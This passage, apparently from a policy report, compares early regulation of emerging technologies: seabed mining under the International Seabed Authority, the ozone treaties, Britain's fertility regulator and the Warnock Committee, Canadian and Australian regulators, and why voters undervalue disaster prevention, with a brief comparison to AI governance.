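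More than 170 states belong to the Authority, and its powers put it near the top of the ladder. Nobody under a member's jurisdiction may explore or mine the international seabed without a contract from it. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the Authority can extend it by up to five years at a time. Each application must include an assessment of the likely environmental effects. The Convention also lets the Authority inspect equipment, fine contractors and order them to stop work in an emergency. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has never approved a mine, partly because its members have not agreed on a mining code, the rules for commercial mining.

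### What happened when companies wanted to mine

Demand for battery metals revived interest in the nodules in the 2010s, and the Authority began work on the mining code in 2014. Under the 1994 Agreement, any single member whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Authority's council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application and can provisionally approve it under whatever rules exist.

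Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, used the clause in June 2021. Nauru gave notice, in a letter that the International Seabed Authority (2021) circulated to its members, that a company it sponsored, Nauru Ocean Resources, intended to apply to mine. The company is a wholly owned subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, according to the news report *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline*. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve an application or only to consider one, and the council declared that nobody should mine until the rules were complete.

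The Metals Company never tested that declaration. In March 2025 it announced that its American subsidiary would apply under the 1980 law instead. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025), which President Trump signed on 24 April, directed officials to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond national waters. It also required a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits would be feasible, so the administration had not entirely dropped the idea behind Part XI.

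In March 2026 the agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), received the company's combined application to explore and mine. The area lies in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where most of the Authority's contracts are. In August NOAA found that the application contained the required information and announced a public hearing for 13 October, according to its *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). Two conservation groups sued in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity accuses the agency of withholding documents the public had a right to see in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In early November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next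 Month* (2026).

A separate American sale in November 2026 was less contentious legally because the site is in US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million (about 19 cents an acre) for access to 31.5 million acres, an area nearly as large as England.

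The Authority has had difficulty responding to a company that operates both inside and outside its system. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were complying with their contracts. Two of them challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled on 18 July 2026 that it could continue but that the Authority had to tell the firms more about the procedure. The same month, the Authority's council found that the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary had met the criteria for renewal and extended its exclusive exploration rights by five years, although its American sister company was seeking permits for many of the same areas (Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026)). The council did not finish the mining code and postponed further negotiation to March 2027.

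Members have not followed the American example. At the July meeting they unanimously reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in international waters, and the number of countries calling for a moratorium or pause reached 46. Members could not agree on whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the Convention. American officials replied that they had not yet approved any application.

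Even a country that never joined the Convention may be bound by some of the duties in it. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects beforehand have become customary law, which binds every state, and are separate from the dispute over who owns the nodules. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift out of the licensed area, so the United States could not confine the effects to its own licensees' sites. The argument gives other governments grounds for a complaint, but not a court that can make the United States stop, since Washington has not accepted the tribunal's authority.

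### The ozone treaties

The ozone agreements are a mixed case, because the damage had begun and a profitable industry was causing it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The American government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers fought wider controls.

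In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to share research but not to cut their use of CFCs. Eight weeks later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the first warning. It committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

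Before anyone published the discovery of the ozone hole, governments had agreed at Vienna to keep negotiating on CFCs and to aim for a treaty by 1987. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the Protocol's negotiators worked mainly from forecasts of slower losses worldwide. The discovery fits the definition of a warning shot well because it made the subject urgent for politicians and voters, but it did not start the process.

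Profitable substitutes from DuPont, the largest CFC maker, and a fund for developing countries both came after 1985, although The Option Space argues that they and nearly everything else needed for a treaty were ready by then. In 1986 DuPont said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the Protocol was complete, and governments set up the fund in 1990. The Protocol therefore helped bring about the substitutes, because companies could see from it that the market for CFCs would shrink. Governments then strengthened it repeatedly. Every country has ratified it, and the use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by 98% since 1990.

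### What made early agreement possible

| Agreement | What states gave up | Value at the time | How others can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Bases, weapons tests, new claims | Low | Entry to any station | No known military base |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | Mining without a licence | Low | Inspection | Never in force |
| Madrid Protocol, 1991 | All mining | Low | Inspection | No mines |
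| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Tracking from a distance | No proven breach |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | National control of lunar mining | Very low | Visits to stations | Fewer than 20 members |
| Seabed rules, 1982 and 1994 | Mining without the Authority's contract | Low in 1994, higher since | Watching ships | Over 170 members, not the US |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Half of CFC use, later nearly all | High | Production and trade figures | Every country |

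International rules are easier to agree on before an industry exists, because no company has factories or workers to protect. But the Moon Agreement failed even though no lunar mining industry existed, and the ozone treaties succeeded against an established industry once its largest firm saw a market in substitutes. Low immediate value also made it easier for governments to accept limits in Antarctica and in orbit, yet most refused to share lunar minerals that were worth nothing to them in 1979.

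The type of promise each treaty required seems to explain more. In Antarctica and in orbit, every state promised to refrain from the same thing, so each got its rivals' restraint in return for its own. Under the Moon Agreement and the original Part XI, the countries with the best technology were to share future income with the rest, and they had little to gain from that. The seabed rules attracted industrial states only after the 1994 Agreement removed much of what those states would have had to hand over.

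Having few negotiators also helped in 1959, when twelve countries took part, and in 1966, when two did most of the bargaining over space. The 1988 minerals convention shows the limits of this explanation. Only about twenty governments negotiated it, but so many of them had a veto that two refusals were enough to defeat it.

States may also find it easier to agree on rules while they do not know who would benefit without them. Suppose two rivals could each develop an orbiting weapon, and the first to get it would gain 10 while the other would lose 30. If each thinks it has an even chance of being first, each expects to lose 10, and both prefer a ban. Once one of them is sure of winning, it expects to gain 10 and has no reason to sign. This explanation fits 1966, when neither superpower could be certain of leading in space for long. It also fits the difficulty of reaching agreement on the seabed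 in the 1970s, when everyone knew which countries had the technology and which had mines on land to protect. The explanation is hard to test further because nobody recorded what governments believed their chances were.

Ease of inspection only partly explains where states have agreed on rules. Antarctic stations are few and hard to hide, and the right to enter them probably reassured both superpowers in 1959. Yet both later accepted the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without any right to inspect satellites. Mining ships in the Pacific are easy to find, but the seabed dispute is about who may license them, which better surveillance would not settle.

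Much of the sceptical reading is therefore right, and Antarctica itself supports it. States took what was worth taking there. Soviet trawlers stripped the waters around South Georgia of marbled rockcod in the early 1970s, a decade before a fisheries convention took effect, and that convention still allows fishing. The main evidence against the sceptical reading is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments gave up a product that their citizens bought every day, although cheap substitutes soon made this easier.

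The seabed case only partly supports the sceptics. As they would predict, the rising value of seabed minerals led Nauru to press for quick approval and a company to turn from the Authority to the United States. But it also led dozens of countries to ask for a pause, and no member has yet licensed mining outside the Authority. The United States did not break a promise, because it never joined the Convention. Its own seabed mining law is older than the Convention, and NOAA issued four exploration licences under that law in 1984, though nobody has mined under one. So far, incomplete membership has weakened the regime more than members breaking their commitments.

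The Montreal Protocol's negotiators planned for countries that stayed out by barring members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join would have lost most of its market. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids its members to recognise rights to nodules mined without the Authority's permission, but it contains no comparable trade ban. Members could still make unilateral mining difficult. For example, The Metals Company's mining ship belongs to Allseas, which has its headquarters in Switzerland, a member of the Authority.

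## Statutory regulators for reproductive and genetic technologies

The International Seabed Authority cannot bind everyone in the Pacific, but a national parliament can bind everyone on its own territory. The difficulty is getting a majority to vote for a regulator before anyone has been hurt. The British Parliament voted for one to oversee fertility treatment and embryo research, and the Australian Parliament voted for one to oversee genetic engineering. Canada's Parliament did so too, but the agency it created closed in 2012 without ever licensing a clinic.

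### Louise Brown and the Warnock Committee

Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978, after doctors fertilised her mother's egg in a laboratory and placed the embryo in the womb, a procedure called in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical research, had refused to fund the work in 1971. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) explains that the council thought it unethical to transfer such embryos without good evidence that the babies would be normal. Brown's healthy birth eased that worry but left open what scientists might do with embryos that were never placed in a womb.

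In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, a moral philosopher. Peter Braude, a doctor who later lobbied MPs for embryo research, thinks ministers did so because they did not know what else to do. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of that lobby, reported his view. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It never published this material, so outsiders cannot trace how the evidence affected its conclusions.

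The committee reported in July 1984 with 63 recommendations. The most important was that Parliament create an independent statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee also wanted to make it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Three of its 16 members would have banned embryo research altogether.

At about the fifteenth day, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks the start of the body's layout, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit therefore had some biological meaning, and it was easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count days. It did not restrict research at the time, since no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. An American government ethics board had already proposed the same limit in 1979, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research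 become the 28‐day rule?*, but the board lapsed the following year and Congress never turned its advice into law.

### How the threat of a ban created support for a regulator

The MRC, the British Medical Association and the Church of England all welcomed the Warnock Report, but most speakers in Parliament opposed any research on embryos when peers debated the report in October 1984 and MPs in November. On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos except to help a particular woman become pregnant. Anti-abortion MPs withdrew bills of their own to make room for it. On 15 February 1985 the House of Commons backed Powell's bill by 238 votes to 66.

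After almost four in five voting MPs supported a criminal ban, researchers had a strong reason to want a licensing body, because it was the best outcome they could realistically expect. When nobody was threatening their work, such a body could offer them little except paperwork and delays.

This change of attitude began before Powell's bill. On 13 November 1984, two weeks after the hostile debate in the Lords, senior figures from the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists agreed to recommend a voluntary licensing body. MRC officials believed that the responsible minister, Norman Fowler, was about to ask for one. Braude recalls that the body first met three days before Powell's bill appeared, while Theodosiou and Johnson date its formation to March 1985. On either account, the doctors and scientists were already planning it in response to the mood in Parliament, and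 Powell's success made the plan urgent.

The Voluntary Licensing Authority inspected clinics and laboratories and issued licences, though the law did not require anyone to hold one. *Species Choice and Model Use* quotes the Authority's rules for research, which required applicants to explain why animal studies could not answer their question and to name a clinical purpose. MPs could therefore see a licensing system in operation five years before they voted on one.

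Braude and his colleagues also lobbied, writing briefings for MPs and sitting up at night in Parliament's corridors while a committee went through Powell's bill. The MRC lent them a member of staff. The bill ran out of time in June 1985, after its opponents made long speeches to prevent a final vote.

The campaigners' best argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors take a cell from an embryo a few days old and test it for an inherited disease before deciding whether to transfer the embryo. Nobody had yet done this in humans, and the Warnock Report had two paragraphs on it. Powell lost some of his allies by approving of PGD, because it meant discarding affected embryos. The scientists replied that his bill would ban the research that PGD required. In a poll in April 1985, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked people to suppose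 that it would help eliminate genetic diseases. By January 1988 the campaign's briefing for MPs had five lines on IVF and 28 on preventing disability.

The government held a consultation in December 1986, in which 70% of responses supported a statutory licensing authority, and published a plan for legislation in 1987. According to *Fertile ground for debate*, a Times Higher Education review of the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the controversy, ministers tacitly sided with the scientists and delayed until opinion had shifted. Delay usually weakens a bill after a disaster because people lose interest, but here it probably saved the regulator, since a law passed in 1985 would have been much closer to Powell's bill.

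Ministers also avoided taking responsibility for the moral question by planning to let MPs choose between research under strict limits and what amounted to a ban, as The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported at the time. On 23 April 1990 the Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193. Five days earlier a team led by Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital in London had announced the first pregnancy after PGD, and Winston thought the news had decisively changed MPs' minds. But the margin was 171 votes, so one late announcement probably did not decide the result, though five years of argument about inherited disease may well have. The promise of a regulator also helped, because MPs who were uneasy about research could vote to have it supervised. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the regulator's creation crucial to the law's passage because it made scientists publicly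 accountable.

### What the British regulator can do

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991. It has powers on the top two rungs of the ladder.

- It licenses clinics, storage centres and research laboratories. Creating or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime.
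- It must inspect licensed premises at least once every two years.
- It can attach conditions to a licence, shorten it, suspend it or revoke it.
- It issues a code of practice, which it can update without a new law.

LaTourelle's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* gives the maximum prison sentence for breaking the Act's rules as ten years. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic. It gets most of its money from licence and treatment fees, and its board is not limited to specialists. Ruth Deech, a lawyer who once chaired the HFEA, recalled in a 2026 parliamentary debate that her fellow members included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Hansard, 2026).

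Mitochondrial donation shows how the HFEA handles a technique that the original Act did not foresee. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a few genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in those genes can cause severe illness or early death. In one form of the treatment, embryologists fertilise both the mother's egg and a donor's, then replace the main genetic material in the donor's egg with that from the mother's. The resulting embryo has its parents' main genetic material and the donor's healthy mitochondria.

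Before Parliament changed the law, an expert panel convened by the HFEA assessed the safety of mitochondrial donation several times. The Commons approved the change by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* describes how the panel then met again before the HFEA would consider any application. A clinic in Newcastle received a licence in 2017, but it must still ask permission for each patient. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, and 25 had undergone the procedure. According to Newcastle Hospitals, seven women had given birth to eight babies, none of whom showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Eight young children are too few to rule out later problems. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for such treatment since the end of 2015, so American doctors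 have had no comparable way to find out whether it works.

### Whether the 1990 Act still fits

In *Modernising fertility law* (November 2023), the HFEA asked the government for fifteen changes to the law. It wanted the power to fine clinics, because suspending a licence can interrupt patients' treatment. It also wanted to inspect risky clinics more often and well-run ones less often. It asked Parliament to simplify the rules on consent, let the families of donor-conceived children learn the donor's identity from birth, and make it easier to accommodate new techniques.

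Many of the requests stem from a change in the market. Patients now pay privately for 73% of treatment, and investors own many clinics in large groups, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026). Clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments often backed by little evidence, and in July 2026 a minister confirmed that the Act gives no power to ban them (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*). Online companies can arrange almost everything except the procedures that need a licensed clinic. When one of them, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024, the HFEA had no authority over it, so patients had to complain to trading standards officers, who deal with consumer disputes. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) finds the licensing model remarkably resilient and notes that other areas of medicine have adopted it, but agrees that Warnock's committee did not foresee a lucrative fertility market.

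When the House of Lords debated the Act on 4 June 2026, Deech asked for a parliamentary committee and a draft bill. Winston went further and called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose". He thought the special treatment of IVF had outlived its usefulness, and complained that inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next although nothing had changed. He added that a colleague had given up embryo research as a result. Both speakers had a stake, Deech as a former head of the regulator and Winston as a scientist it had regulated. The government's spokesperson, Baroness Blake, accepted that the law needed updating but ruled out a bill in the current session of Parliament.

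The 14-day limit is under pressure for a different reason. Laboratories can now keep embryos alive up to the limit, so research stops because of the law rather than the technology. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, recommended a new limit of 30 days. The HFEA would set a shorter, enforceable limit for any project that did not need the full period. The original rule did not restrict scientists' work when they accepted it, much as the ban on bombs in orbit did not restrict governments when they agreed to it. Parliament has kept the 14-day rule even though it now restricts research.

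The Act does not cover models of early embryos, which scientists can grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm. In Britain, only a voluntary code covers them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to treat the models separately from embryos, and warns that a legal interpretation that classed the two together has effectively halted the research in Australia.

### Victoria's earlier law

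The 1990 Act created the first dedicated regulator, and the HFEA describes the Act as the first law of its kind in the world, but the Australian state of Victoria had passed a statute on IVF six years earlier. Doctors in Melbourne were among the leaders in the field, and in 1982 the state appointed a committee under Louis Waller, a law professor. In 1984 newspapers around the world reported that a couple had died in a plane crash and left two frozen embryos in a Melbourne hospital, with no law to settle what should happen to them.

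Victoria's parliament passed the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act in November 1984, four months after the Warnock Report. Hospitals needed a minister's approval to offer IVF, and a standing committee had to approve experiments on embryos. The Act banned fertilising eggs purely for research. Much of it did not take effect until 1988, and by then parliament had amended it to allow some experiments during roughly the first day after fertilisation.

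Victoria passed its law when British MPs were most hostile to embryo research, and that law was much stricter on research than Britain's 1990 law. This fits the view that British scientists gained from the delay, although comparing two places with different politics provides only weak evidence. Victoria also changed its regulator more often. A 1995 law set up a separate licensing authority, a 2008 law replaced it with another, and in 2025 the state's health department took over.

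### Why Canada's agency failed

Canada started later than Britain and moved more slowly. The federal government appointed a royal commission on reproductive technologies in 1989. Its members quarrelled, the government dismissed four of them in 1991, and the rest recommended a national licensing body in 1993. In 1995 the health minister asked doctors and researchers to stop several practices, including paying women for their eggs, but nobody enforced the request. A bill introduced in 1996 died when the government called an election. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004.

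The Act banned human cloning, payment for surrogacy and the sale of eggs and sperm. It also created an agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, to license clinics and laboratories. The agency opened in 2006, but the health department never finished most of the regulations the agency needed, so agency staff had almost nothing to enforce.

Under Canada's constitution, the provinces regulate hospitals and medical practice. Federal legislators therefore based the entire Act on their power over criminal law, and Quebec challenged most of the licensing scheme. In December 2010, four Supreme Court judges voted to uphold everything, four voted to strike down everything Quebec had challenged, and the ninth, Thomas Cromwell, sided with the second group on most of it. The bans on cloning and payment survived because Quebec had not challenged them, but most of the licensing system was struck down.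 The government announced in its 2012 budget that it would close the agency, and did so that autumn.

The ruling made closure almost inevitable, but the agency was already weak. It had existed for four years without issuing a licence, partly because officials were waiting for the courts. Canada also had no equivalent of Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority, so its clinics had never got used to national inspections, and few doctors or scientists had a reason to defend the agency when the government closed it. If Ottawa had first made an agreement with the provinces, the licensing powers might have survived in provincial law. The remaining bans still have some force. In 2013 a consultant who had paid surrogates and egg donors was fined C$60,000.

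### Two regulators founded on forecasts of harm

Australia is also a federation, but its governments avoided Canada's problem when they regulated genetic engineering. The Australian Academy of Science set up a committee to review gene-splicing experiments in 1975, the year biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for such work. Government committees took over in the 1980s. Most researchers followed their advice, partly because public funding depended on it, but the committees could not punish anyone who ignored it. By the late 1990s, companies wanted to plant genetically modified crops commercially, and shoppers had begun to object to modified ingredients in food.

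Australia's federal parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 2000, and the Gene Technology Regulator started work in June 2001. The states signed an agreement with the federal government and passed matching laws, so the scheme did not depend on federal powers alone. Scrutiny rises with the risk. Some routine experiments need no approval, others need a check by a laboratory's own safety committee, and anyone who wants to release a modified organism into the environment needs a licence. The Regulator assesses the risks and consults the public before granting a licence. It can later suspend or cancel the licence, and can have offenders prosecuted.

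No modified organism had caused serious harm in Australia before 2000. Legislators acted on a forecast of harm, and 25 years of voluntary review had shown which experiments deserved attention. The industry also wanted a clear route to market. But the Regulator may consider only health and the environment, so the states had to deal with farmers' fears of losing export customers. After the Regulator approved modified canola in 2003, several states banned commercial planting for years.

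American nuclear regulation is an older case of the same kind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the country's first full-scale nuclear power station did not open until 1957. The Act came before any commercial reactor accident, but the danger was already evident, since atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and an accident in 1952 had badly damaged a Canadian research reactor. The government could also easily attach conditions to a technology it had owned outright. But Congress also told the Commission to promote nuclear power. In 1956 the Commission let a company build a reactor near Detroit despite doubts from its own safety advisers, and part of the fuel melted ten years later, though nobody was hurt. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened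 the following year.

### Measures of success

| Regime | First inquiry or committee | Law | Start of regulation | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | None comparable | 1954 | 1950s | Regulator separated from promotion in 1975 |
| Victoria, IVF | 1982 | 1984 | Mostly 1988 | Two later authorities, now the health department |
| Britain, IVF and embryos | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | Still licensing |
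| Australia, gene technology | 1975 | 2000 | 2001 | Still licensing |
| Canada, IVF and embryos | 1989 | 2004 | Agency opened 2006 | Closed in 2012, no licences issued |

A low accident count is weak evidence that regulators like these work. It is easier to check whether they operate and adapt, whether people comply and whether the public trusts them.

Every British clinic that provides IVF needs a licence from the HFEA. More than 52,000 patients had fertility treatment in Britain in 2023, compared with about 6,000 IVF patients in 1991. Compliance looks good, with incidents in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25. That figure doesn't cover overpriced add-ons or misleading advertising, which now worry the regulator. The HFEA takes some credit for a large fall in twin and triplet pregnancies, the biggest health risk of IVF, and says it achieved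 this by working with doctors and patients. It has no direct power over the few clinics where multiple births remain common, but its power to take away licences makes persuasion easier.

Ministers and Parliament have widened the permitted purposes of research, opened treatment to more kinds of family and allowed mitochondrial donation, but the way the HFEA regulates has not changed since 1990. Patients and researchers lobbied for the new science, while a power to fine clinics has had no comparable support.

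In *The HFEA at 30*, an essay for the regulator's anniversary, chief executive Peter Thompson credits the HFEA's rules with maintaining public trust. He is not a neutral judge, but votes in the Commons offer some support for his view. By wide margins, MPs backed a ban on embryo research in 1985, then approved research under licence in 1990 and mitochondrial donation in 2015. Because different parliaments were voting on different questions, the results show a broad change in attitude but not how much of it the HFEA caused.

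### Warnock as a model for AI

In January 2026 Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, proposed an inquiry into AI similar to that of Warnock's committee, according to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026). She argued that the committee had settled what people ought to do with a global technology that offered great opportunities and caused great fear. She thought Britain's AI Security Institute does good scientific work on what AI models can do but does not consider what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to develop a moral framework and then a legal one.

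The comparison has a serious weakness, because moral controversy drove the British law much more than any forecast of harm. Powell's supporters believed that destroying an embryo was wrong in itself, however safe the experiment. Their conviction gave Parliament a reason to act without a disaster. Many fears about AI concern accidents, misuse and loss of control, and people who agree about right and wrong can still disagree about how likely these are. A committee like Warnock's is better suited to deciding what society will permit than to estimating such risks. The Australian and American laws are closer precedents for acting on predicted harm, though both governments had years of technical experience to draw on.

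Warnock's committee also proposed a simple limit on embryo research, 14 days, that an inspector could check. Nobody has an equally clear measure of when an AI system becomes dangerous. Nine years passed between the committee's appointment and the HFEA's opening, so an AI inquiry that began in 2026 and kept to the same timetable would produce a working regulator in 2035. Britain relied on voluntary licensing for much of the wait, which embryologists accepted because they feared a ban. The AI Security Institute could run a similar voluntary scheme in the meantime only if developers had as much to lose by refusing to cooperate.

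## Why bodies created in advance tend to be advisory

Most bodies founded on a forecast can only study a danger and recommend responses, although Britain gave its fertility regulator licensing powers before any disaster had occurred, and Australia did the same for its gene technology regulator. Companies resist controls far more than advice, voters seldom notice prevention, and early on nobody may know how to tell a safe use of a technology from a dangerous one. Courts can also be wary of powers that rest on a prediction. These obstacles often occur together, but some are easier to overcome than others.

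### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified regulation by who bears its costs and who enjoys its benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the book that set out this scheme and lists the four kinds of politics that result. The table adds an example of each.

| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics (a national pension) | Client politics (a subsidy for one crop) |
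| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics (a pollution limit for power stations) | Interest group politics (a dispute between railways and shippers over freight rates) |

Preventive regulation usually leads to entrepreneurial politics. A few companies would bear the cost, and Mancur Olson's theory of groups predicts that they would organise more easily than the scattered people a licence would protect. Before an accident, nobody knows who the victims would be, so somebody has to campaign on their behalf. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* describes how campaigners mobilise "inattentive publics", voters who support a goal but do not follow what legislators do about it. Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and challengers could use those labels at the next election. Once he had roused voters several times, the threat of doing so again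 was often enough.

An advisory body avoids most of this conflict because it costs companies almost nothing. Legislators can vote for one without making enemies, and can tell worried voters that they have acted.

Wilson's scheme is harder to apply to a new technology. DeLong repeats an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Legislators who act before an industry exists are usually in that position. In three cases, however, the law offered the regulated side concentrated benefits as well as concentrated costs, so the people best placed to block it had a reason to support it. American airlines in the 1920s wanted federal safety rules so that the public would fly. Private companies could not own a reactor until the 1954 Act offered them licences, and British embryologists preferred licensing to a ban.

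### What voters reward

Elections may also discourage governments from preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in an American county after spending unusually large sums there on disaster relief or preparedness. They compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each election. Relief included compensation for farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood defences and hurricane planning. The comparison allowed for each county's usual voting habits, national swings, recent disaster damage and the party's previous result there.

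An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the president's party's share of the vote, while preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not, for example, grants to clear debris from a town.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, was associated with about 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, the researchers added later savings, discounted for interest and wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar. This is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project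 on the list would probably have returned less. Despite these returns, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness.

County results cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 about their views on prevention and relief. In the first survey, 69% would have prioritised prevention and 20% relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

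People may say this in a survey and vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of the 11 in the comparison, against 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. With so few referendums, one more defeat would have put the approval rate for preparedness slightly below 75%. This is good evidence that voters will accept prevention when asked, but not that they prefer it to other causes.

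The two studies are compatible because the surveys told people what a governor had spent, while real voters may never hear about a flood that was prevented. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that a backlash is unlikely if officials explain what the money is for. Politicians may not believe this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on separate research, reports that legislators are still more willing to pay for relief than for preparedness.

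Information changes opinions modestly. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Those who received no extra information gave preparedness about $44 million on average. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more. Personal experience of a disaster made no consistent difference. If that holds generally, disasters change policy more by changing what politicians and campaigners can do than by teaching victims to value prevention.

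All this research concerns public spending, and a safety regulator costs taxpayers very little, so it explains why governments underfund flood defences better than why they withhold the power to license. It is still relevant to licensing because a politician who fights an industry over a licence makes opponents immediately and may never get credit for the accident the licence prevents.

### Standards and proof

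A licensing officer needs a test that an applicant can pass or fail. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no such test, but their successors in 1852 had the pressure test. Before a technology has caused accidents, there may be no such test. A regulator that has to invent one may ban harmless work or approve dangerous work, whereas an advisory committee can report that it does not know whether the work is safe.

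This is a better argument against writing detailed rules into a statute than against giving a regulator powers. A legislature can let the regulator revise its own rules, as Britain's fertility regulator does with its code of practice. Inspectors can also check precautions when they cannot measure the danger.

Courts also make it harder to regulate before harm has been shown. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical known to cause leukaemia. The workplace safety agency had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one without first showing that exposure under the old limit posed a significant risk. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against several European countries' bans on particular genetically modified crops because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. In 2010 the judges on Canada's Supreme Court who wanted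 to strike down the fertility law's licensing system found that Parliament was regulating ordinary medical practice, not suppressing a harm as criminal law requires.

A legislature can still act early under these rulings, but they make the burden of proof important. If an agency must justify every limit, the company benefits when evidence is lacking. Under premarket approval, the applicant has to supply the evidence, and without it the product stays off the market.

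### Recombinant DNA and the power of grants

American policy on recombinant DNA shows all of these pressures. The technique, from the early 1970s, joins genetic material from different organisms and can, for example, make bacteria produce insulin. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, recounts how scientists at a conference in June 1973 worried that someone might accidentally turn a harmless organism into a dangerous one. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a panel. The panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments and proposed an international conference and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The NIH set up the committee in October 1974, four months before the international conference met.

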